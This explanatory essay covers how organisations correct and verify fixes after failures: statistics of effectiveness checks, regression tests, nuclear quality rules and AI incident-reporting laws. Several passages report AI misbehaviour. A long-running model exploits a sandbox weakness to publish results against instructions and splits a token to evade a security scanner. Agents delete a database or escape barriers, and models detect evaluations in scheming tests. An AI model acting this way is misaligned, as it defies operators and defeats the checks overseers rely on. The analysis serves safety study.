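The remaining objection is that harm continues while the organisation prepares a better solution. A warehouse may wait months for a new lift, and workers go on carrying boxes down the stairs in the meantime. Suppose a chatbot gives ten harmful answers a month. A patch is ready almost at once and stops 60% of them, while a repair of the cause takes three months and stops 95%. If the two work independently, the first year looks like this:

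| Response | Harmful answers in the first year |
|---|---|
| Patch only | 48 |
| Repair only | 34.5 |
| Patch at once, then repair | 13.8 |

The patch provides most of its benefit in the first three months. If the company removed it once the repair was in place, the total would rise only to 16.5, so the company could reasonably remove it if it also blocks many harmless questions. To make sure the repair still happens after complaints die down, the company can give the patch an expiry date and name someone to finish the repair.

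This arithmetic doesn't suit failures that could kill someone or damage other people's systems, because even 12 in three months would be too many. In those cases the company should switch off the dangerous function until the repair is ready, and accept the lost work. The repair can be quick if the company gives it priority. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and in that time its own agents found previously unknown flaws that would have let them escape again.

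## Checking whether the action worked

OpenAI had its own agents attack the new barriers during its September pause, so it found flaws before it relied on them. Most organisations check a repair later and less thoroughly, and many only confirm that somebody made it. A full check covers three things, which can have different answers:

| What to check | At the chemical plant | For the agent that deleted a database |
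|---|---|---|
| Staff carried out the action | All 60 missing valve labels are back | The agent can no longer delete live records |
| The same failure has stopped | Nobody opens the caustic valve by mistake | The live database survives when engineers rerun the situation |
| Related failures have become rarer | Operators mix up fewer pumps and switches | Agents do less damage of other kinds, such as overwriting backups |

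The plant could replace every label, and an operator could still reach for the left-hand valve out of habit. Or a lock could end the mix-ups at that valve while managers keep writing work orders that cause problems elsewhere.

Nuclear operators make a similar distinction. The *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body, compared practice at several power plants in 2000 and listed implementation, effectiveness and trending as separate elements. Trending means counting problems by type over time, which works only if the types stay comparable. So when the U.S. Department of Energy retired some of its cause codes in 2024, it suggested equivalents for matching old records to new ones. Without that matching, retiring a code could make a type of error seem to disappear.

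### Effectiveness reviews in the nuclear industry

A nuclear site manages its repairs through a corrective action programme, in which staff record problems, rank them, look for causes and track the remedies. "Corrective" has ISO's wider meaning here, so it covers a new lock as well as retraining.

The effort put into a problem depends on how serious it is. One programme description published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires staff to analyse the causes of a significant event and check whether the same condition exists elsewhere in the facility. Once the corrective actions are complete, staff assess whether they worked, and management reviews the assessment. A minor problem goes to one responsible person, who may do no more than record it for trend analysis.

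The simplest check is whether anyone has carried out the action, and deadlines help with this. According to EFCOG, other federal agencies set tighter deadlines than the Energy Department, such as six months from finding the problem, and send extension requests to higher levels of management.

The later assessment is called an effectiveness review. Berkeley Lab's *What exactly is an Effectiveness Review (ER)?* (2026) describes how one works at a national laboratory. Reviewers read the original root cause analysis and the updated procedures, watch people work, examine performance figures and interview staff. They then judge the fix effective, partially effective or ineffective. If the fix is not fully effective, the laboratory has to develop new or revised actions.

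At the chemical plant, reviewers would confirm that the painters' work order now mentions labels. They would also watch an operator drain a tank, preferably at night, and ask whether anyone has found a way around the new lock. They might find that operators leave the key in it all week, which no document would reveal. Operators drain each tank once a week, so a review after one month would cover only about four uses of each lock.

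EFCOG describes inadequate follow-up of this kind as a common weakness. The research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was an extreme case. In February 2021, a fuel element that staff had not latched properly was damaged there. *NCNR Corrective Action Program Implementation* (Gahan, 2023) reports that the reactor's corrective action programme turned out to be "both ineffective and poorly implemented", and that staff had learned to see it as a paperwork exercise at best. An order made a rebuilt programme part of the reactor's licence, although a research reactor lacks the resources to copy a power plant's programme.

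An assessment quoted by Clark (2026), who writes for a company that sells root cause analysis, found NIST's actions sufficient to prevent another undetected latching failure. But it also found that the analysis hadn't gone deep enough into organisational and cultural causes, which put the long-term prevention of this and similar events in doubt.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Suppose the warehouse has averaged four injuries a year for a long time, and has two in the year after it starts a handrail programme. That drop alone does not show that the programme halved injuries.

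If injuries occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With λ injuries expected, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) ÷ k!

For λ = 4, the chances of zero, one and two injuries are 1.8%, 7.3% and 14.7%. So the warehouse would have two or fewer injuries in about 24% of years even if the programme did nothing.

If the programme halved the rate, two or fewer injuries would occur in about 68% of years. The quiet year is therefore 2.8 times as likely with a programme this good as with a useless one, which is some evidence, but not enough to convince someone with serious doubts. It would take about five years to tell the two apart fairly reliably. The warehouse would then expect 20 injuries with a useless programme and ten with a good one. The chance of 12 or fewer would be 4% with the useless programme and 79% with the good one.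 A company with ten similar warehouses could collect as much data in six months.

Real injury counts vary more than the formula predicts because one forklift accident can hurt three people. Unusually good and bad years are therefore more common, so a year with few injuries is even weaker evidence that the action worked than the formula implies.

Regression to the mean can also make a useless programme look effective, and it may have inflated the results at Krause's 73 sites. An extreme result is usually partly luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself. Suppose the warehouse starts its programme after a year with seven injuries. If the underlying average is still four, the next year will have fewer than seven about 89% of the time even if the programme has no effect, and the expected fall is 43%. The warehouse should therefore compare the new figure with its average over many years, and with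 similar warehouses that changed nothing.

A developer can fool herself in the same way. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on every one of 1,000 prompts. She tries each prompt once and gets about 50 failures. She then applies a useless patch and reruns those 50 prompts, and only two or three fail. The patch appears to have stopped 95% of the failures. If she also reran the 50 prompts on the unpatched model, she would see the same drop.

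When injuries are too few to show whether an action worked, investigators can count something more frequent. The conveyor crew clear about eight jams a shift, so an observer could watch 100 jams in 13 shifts. If the crew hardly ever locked the belt out before and now do so 95 times in 100, chance can't explain the change, although the observer's presence might. The measure must also be closely linked to harm. A lockout clearly prevents someone from restarting the belt, but in Amtrak's first Chicago trial the share of safe behaviours rose with no discernible change in injuries.

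### How many clean runs are enough

An engineer can rerun a software failure thousands of times instead of waiting for years. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The rule gives these requirements:

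| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20, like the request that one clean rerun couldn't clear | 60 |
| 1 in 500, like the agent that deleted the database in 2 of 1,000 runs | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

All the runs have to succeed. If one fails, the engineer needs about 47,000 runs to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. She should also choose the number of runs in advance, because otherwise she can stop whenever the results look good.

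Even after 30,000 clean runs, a popular service could still cause a lot of harm. At ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures daily. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A company might accept that risk for wrong answers about opening hours, but hardly for advice to take a dangerous dose.

Barriers that don't depend on the model are also preferable because they are easier to check. An engineer can confirm that an agent lacks permission to delete records by inspecting the settings and trying a few deletions, because ordinary access controls give the same result each time. The engineer would need thousands of runs to show that an agent with that permission will almost never misuse it.

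The 3/n rule also assumes that every failure is recognised. If the scoring program misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The test also needs many different prompts, not just many runs of the same ones. Suppose a fault affects only one kind of request, which makes up one in 200 requests. If an engineer picks 300 requests at random, there is a 22% chance that none of them is of that kind, and running each one 100 times doesn't change that chance.

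### What test prompts leave out

The bound applies to ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble what people ask. Engineers tend to write short, tidy test prompts, while customers paste in whole documents, change the subject, mix languages and return to a question after 40 messages. Some customers also look for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match those of real use.

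A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two older models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models' growing ability to tell when they are being evaluated may have distorted the results. The drop is large enough to suggest some real improvement, but 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of o3's rate in use.

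A company can get better evidence from real conversations, which avoid the problem of unrealistic prompts. If its service has ten million conversations a day, releasing a repair to 1% of users first will produce about 100,000 conversations a day. People can then check a random sample of these, with the privacy protections the company has promised. The sample will probably miss failures that are rare relative to its size.

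### Turning an incident into a regression test

In software, a regression test is a stored test that engineers rerun after every change to see whether an old fault has returned. The name has nothing to do with regression to the mean. A company can make one from an incident as follows:

1. Rebuild the situation from the saved records, including the earlier conversation, the system prompt, the documents and the tools, in a copy where nothing can do real damage.
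2. Define the failure by its outcome. "A live record is gone" is better than "the agent used the delete command", since an agent can also destroy records by overwriting them.
3. Run the unrepaired system and measure how often it fails. If it never does, the test can't show that a repair worked.
4. Write variants of the request and harmless lookalikes, as Canesse and colleagues did for PatchBench.
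5. Give some variants to the engineers who make the repair, and keep the rest from them.
6. Set the number of runs and the pass mark, then repeat the test after every later change to the system.

The reported prompt alone is a poor test because it is the one request everyone working on the repair has seen. The pharmacy's chatbot could pass every rerun of the paracetamol question and still act on another user's unverified claim to be a nurse.

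The hidden variants should differ in kind from the visible ones. If the pharmacy writes 20 paraphrases of the nurse's question and hides ten at random, the hidden ones will be nearly identical to the rest. The pharmacy would learn more by hiding every question about sleeping pills and every question from a customer who claims to be a doctor. A good result on those would suggest that the repair had changed how readily the chatbot trusts claimed professions.

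Hidden variants also become less reliable as a test the more engineers reuse them. When engineers see which variants failed and adjust the patch, they fit it to those variants. Even if they see only whether the patch passed, repeated attempts make it more likely that a patch will pass by chance. If a useless patch has a 5% chance of passing, and engineers try 20 such patches with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Engineers therefore need to test the final version on fresh variants.

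### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had made tests from its own incidents with a long-horizon model, which could work on a problem for very long periods. When staff used the model under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed.

In one incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then published the results. A shorter test, or one designed around the earlier models' habits, could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI closed the submission quickly,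 but other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

In another incident, a security scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Each step could look harmless on its own, so checking actions individually would miss their combined effect.

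OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into adversarial tests meant to match real tasks in content and length. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It built a monitor that follows the model's work throughout a session and can pause it. With the new safeguards in place, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

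This is a sensible procedure. OpenAI also reports that doing better on the tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. That link is what a company most needs to know about a test, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, or say whether it kept any incidents back for testing. If engineers designed the monitor around the same incidents that they later replayed, the result probably overstates how well the monitor works. OpenAI admits that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, partly because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. A replay without a failure may therefore mean only that the model did nothing the safeguards needed to catch.

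The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Rating this low-severity looks like judging the action by its outcome, which Sandia's course warns against doing with workers.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, which is encouraging about the same failure in the same setting. But in the same month, agents in a separate cyber test without the usual safeguards broke into Hugging Face, so related failures were still happening elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader system of checks introduced after that attack. Models must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development, and OpenAI's own models test the barriers continually,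 not just during a pause.

### When correction spoils the measure

Trying to correct behaviour can also change what people record. A bonus for a low injury rate pays the same whether a worker avoids an injury or hides it, and a worker who expects discipline has another reason not to report one.

Suppose a plant has 20 injuries a year and workers report 80% of them, so its records show 16. Managers introduce a bonus, reporting drops to 50%, and the records show 10. The injury rate appears to have fallen by 38%, though there are still 20 injuries a year. The reverse can happen when managers stop punishing people. If real injuries fall from 20 to 16 while reporting rises from 50% to 90%, recorded injuries rise from 10 to about 14.

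Some Deepwater Horizon crew members hesitated to fill in observation cards, which shows that fear of discipline can suppress reports, but not how many. Amtrak's company-wide injury rate rose 78%, and fuller reporting may explain some or even all of that rise, which suggests that reporting can have a large effect on injury rates. The case against bonuses here rests on the incentive they create to hide injuries. A company's own records can't show how strong that effect is because they omit the hidden injuries.

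If reported minor injuries fall sharply after a company introduces a bonus for low injury counts, but severe ones don't, managers should suspect underreporting, because a bruise is easier to hide than a broken leg. They can also compare the company's injury records with insurance claims, or pay the bonus for completed repairs and reported hazards instead. But paying for hazard reports can encourage pointless ones, like the cards workers filled out to meet Transocean's daily quota.

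Penalising an AI model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI published training guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, the programs that score a model's work in training. They also advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress.

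Complaints about a chatbot, like injury reports, are easy to misread. The number of complaints falls when a repair works, but also when customers give up on the chatbot or can't find the button for reporting a bad answer. The pharmacy should have a pharmacist read a random sample of the chatbot's dosage answers every month, even if nobody has complained.

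## Recording the response and reporting it to others

The pharmacist who samples the chatbot's answers may not have worked there when it recommended twice the safe dose of paracetamol. To judge how the company handled that failure, she needs a record that somebody made at the time, such as this one:

| Entry | What the pharmacy writes |
|---|---|
| Failure | On 3 March the chatbot told a customer who said he was a nurse to give a child twice the safe dose. We saved the conversation, the system prompt and the model version. |
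| Causes considered | It trusts people who claim a profession (likely, because failures fell from 80 to 2 in 200 runs without the claim). It misread the child's age (unlikely, because changing the age made no difference). |
| Action on the act | Refer all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist |
| Action on conditions | Take every dose from a table that a pharmacist has checked |
| Owner | The head of online services, who controls the budget for both actions |
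| Deadline | 4 March for the referrals, 1 June for the table |
| Check | On 1 July, a tester from another team asks 3,000 new dosage questions. One dangerous answer is a fail. |

The form has separate lines for the act and the conditions so that the pharmacy can't just enter the referrals and close the case. If the line for conditions is empty, a reader can ask why the pharmacy didn't change any conditions. If there is a good reason, for instance that the chatbot only got the opening hours wrong, the owner should write it down.

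The record should also include the causes that investigators rejected and the evidence against them, so that the next investigator can consult both if the repair fails a later check. Dates also need care. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template for incident reports asks for an "end date" without defining it. One company could enter the day it fixed the system, and another the day the harm stopped. A simple way to record doubt about a date is to mark it as known, estimated or unknown.

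### Nuclear plants and medical devices

The law requires American nuclear operators to keep records of this kind. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, a copy of the federal regulation as of August 2026, contains 18 criteria for quality assurance, of which Criterion XVI covers corrective action. Operators must promptly identify and correct every "condition adverse to quality", such as a malfunction, a deviation or a defective part. If the condition is significant, they must also find the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report the condition, the cause and the action to the appropriate levels of management. Slides posted by NRC (2009) have the same wording, so this duty has not changed since at least 2009.

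Under this criterion, the chemical plant could simply replace a missing label on a water tank. After the caustic solution reached the river, the plant would have to find out why the labels were missing and make sure the spill couldn't happen again. The criterion doesn't define "significant", so a manager can avoid the search for a cause by rating a failure as minor. It also leaves open whether to coach the operator or fit a lock, as long as the failure doesn't recur.

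Other criteria require that inspectors not be the people who did the work and that auditors have no direct responsibility for the area they audit. Quality staff must have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise safety problems. Each inspection record must name the inspector and state what they observed, whether the result was acceptable and what was done about any deficiency.

The current framework may soon become optional, because on 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed reforms that would let licensees choose a new, internationally aligned quality assurance framework instead.

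Since 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, into its rules for makers of devices sold in the United States, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The standard has separate clauses on what ISO calls corrective action, for failures that have happened, and preventive action, for failures that have not, so an inspector can ask for evidence of both.

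### Laws on reporting AI incidents

Recent AI laws focus on how soon companies must report incidents to authorities. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority.

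California's law is in force, but the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then. New York's RAISE Act, which uses California's definition of an incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite it among the documents that give primary responsibility for monitoring AI to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy it.

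All of these deadlines are for notifying someone, so a company can meet them without repairing anything. Under the European Commission's template, an early report has to cover what went wrong and the likely cause, but the definitive root cause can wait for the final report. This is sensible, because a company rarely understands a failure within two days. For example, xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts changed within a week. The disadvantage, as Sidhu and colleagues note, is that open questions with little guidance may get uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposes a more detailed form, on which a company would say from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and choose from categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance on the system.

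The bigger difference from the nuclear rule is what triggers the duty. A nuclear operator has to act on a deviation even if it harmed nobody, whereas the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, such as a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. Even if the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, its answer to the nurse would not be a serious incident if he noticed the mistake and gave the child the right dose, although the chatbot could give the same answer to the next customer.

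California's definition is slightly wider. Three of its four kinds of incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model, which split an authentication token in two to get it past a security scanner, might meet the first part of that description. Whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and the developer is the first to make it. New York's legislators had considered a much higher threshold of at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, but adopted California's wording instead.

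Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. This would reveal harms that look trivial individually but are serious in total. However, a popular chatbot can fail 1,000 times a day even at a low failure rate, so reading every report would overwhelm the authorities' staff. A monthly count by type would be more useful for common, mild failures. Near misses that could have killed someone are rarer and deserve individual reports.

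### What companies do after an AI failure

Two research groups have used news reports to find out how organisations respond in practice. For *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 articles from three public databases of AI incidents. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to list the actions each article mentioned, and it found some in about 6,900 articles (71%). The model then assigned up to five of 32 labels to each article's actions.

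Twenty-three of those labels came from an earlier list that researchers had compiled from published frameworks for managing AI risk. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine, which account for 40% of all labels assigned (9,629 of 23,994). The additions include withdrawing a feature, pausing a system's use, going to court, paying compensation and denying responsibility. No framework would recommend denying responsibility, so some of these omissions are unsurprising.

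The labels don't distinguish actions that address the act itself from actions that address the conditions behind it, and some of the "actions" are only statements. From an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, the model extracted an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and a statement that thousands of people would be working around the clock to flag content. Removing the channels was containment, but the statement about flagging content was a promise, and a news article from that week can't show whether YouTube kept it.

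Some responses discipline or retrain the user. Courts have penalised lawyers who submitted documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Two lawyers had to pay $5,000 over six false citations, and one in Texas had to pay $2,000 and take a course on generative AI. Penalising them seems fair because lawyers are supposed to check their citations, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from inventing cases for other lawyers.

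The study counts responses, not their results, so despite its title it can't show what works. It also counts some failures more than once, because a famous failure produces many articles. Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed 300 of the model's classifications by hand and found that different prompts changed the share of each category by only 1 to 3%. This small change shows that the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time.

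Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a stricter definition of a response. They examined the AI Incident Database, which held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025. Its editors began tagging official responses from a system's developer or the organisation that deployed it in 2023. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a tagged response.

Most of the 163 reports tagged as responses were tagged wrongly. Only five were official, proactive statements from a responsible company. The rest recorded what victims, parents or legislators did, or quoted a spokesperson replying to a journalist or a regulator. These replies often blamed someone else. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adapt it to their own practice. In the official statements, companies said they intended to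 learn and improve, but according to Richards and colleagues, no company explained what it had learned or would do differently.

The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response, even though it was clear who was responsible. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and people other than the developer or deployer responded. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and the public debate turned to new laws. There were only 48 cases, and editors tagged them inconsistently, so these percentages are weak evidence about companies in general.

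The two studies found responses in 71% of articles and 5% of incidents, respectively, because their definitions of a response differ. Popchanovska and colleagues count a lawsuit, a ban or a denial as a response, whereas the database's definition requires a public acknowledgement from a responsible party. Many organisations evidently do something after a failure, but few explain it publicly.

Neither study can show how often companies find the cause. A developer may retrain a model without telling anyone, and journalists rarely check a year later whether a repair worked. Journalists also prefer surprising failures. The AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on reports in English. A lack of press reports about a company's response is therefore weak evidence that the company did nothing.

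The 2025 study also predates the most detailed accounts that AI companies have published. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy appeared weeks after Richards and colleagues downloaded their data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports on their agents' break-ins in 2026. These accounts cover causes and planned changes, so companies can provide this information. But the companies chose which failures to explain and how much to include.

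### Learning from someone else's failure

An organisation that reads about another's failure can prevent a similar one without suffering it first. This matters most for rare failures. Suppose a faulty type of cable starts a small cockpit fire once in a million flights, and 50 airlines each make 100,000 flights a year. Each airline would have such a fire about once in ten years and might treat it as bad luck. Together they would have about five a year. If investigators trace two of them to the cable and publish the finding, all 50 airlines can replace it, including those that have never had a fire.

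*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a shared American aviation database that combines flight data with expert investigations of technical and human factors. It covers accidents, in which people die or there is substantial damage, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises substantially, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970 and partly credits this practice of recording and sharing failures. The practice probably helped, but aircraft and training also improved over those decades, and the overall decline doesn't show how much each contributed.

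McGregor founded the AI Incident Database on this model, and it can warn people of hazards they hadn't thought of. In one of his examples, a camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer building a self-driving car can read this and add pictures of people to her safety tests without knowing how the Chinese system worked.

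The AI database is much less useful for choosing a repair, because it depends on volunteers who submit links to press articles, whereas aviation has specialist investigators. One exception was the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, when transport authorities investigated and published their findings. A researcher who studied those reports and the press coverage identified 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural.

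Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. Companies that fear blame or lost customers have little reason to report near misses voluntarily.

Even the failures in the database are hard to compare, because the AI systems involved range from chatbots to police software, whereas aircraft share a well-defined way of operating. The database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Richards and colleagues found that the number of reports on an incident often depended on how long one dedicated volunteer kept searching, although McGregor had expected it to indicate public interest. Changes in the number of entries therefore don't show whether AI failures are becoming more common or whether repairs have worked.

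McGregor's other model, a public list of software vulnerabilities, may suit AI better in one respect. It gives each flaw a number that every industry can use, so a bank and a hospital can tell that they have the same problem. That would help with AI because thousands of companies may run the same AI model. If the pharmacy finds that its chatbot trusts anyone who claims to be a nurse, other companies that use the same AI model should test for that fault.

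An AI developer can tell affected customers about a failure without waiting for a better incident database. Nuclear operators must notify affected organisations about parts that don't meet requirements, under Criterion XV of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. An AI developer generally knows which customers use a faulty version through its own service. It could send them the conditions that trigger the failure, the failure rate it measured and a control they can use until the repair is ready. If the details would help attackers, it can inform customers privately first and publish the full report after the repair.
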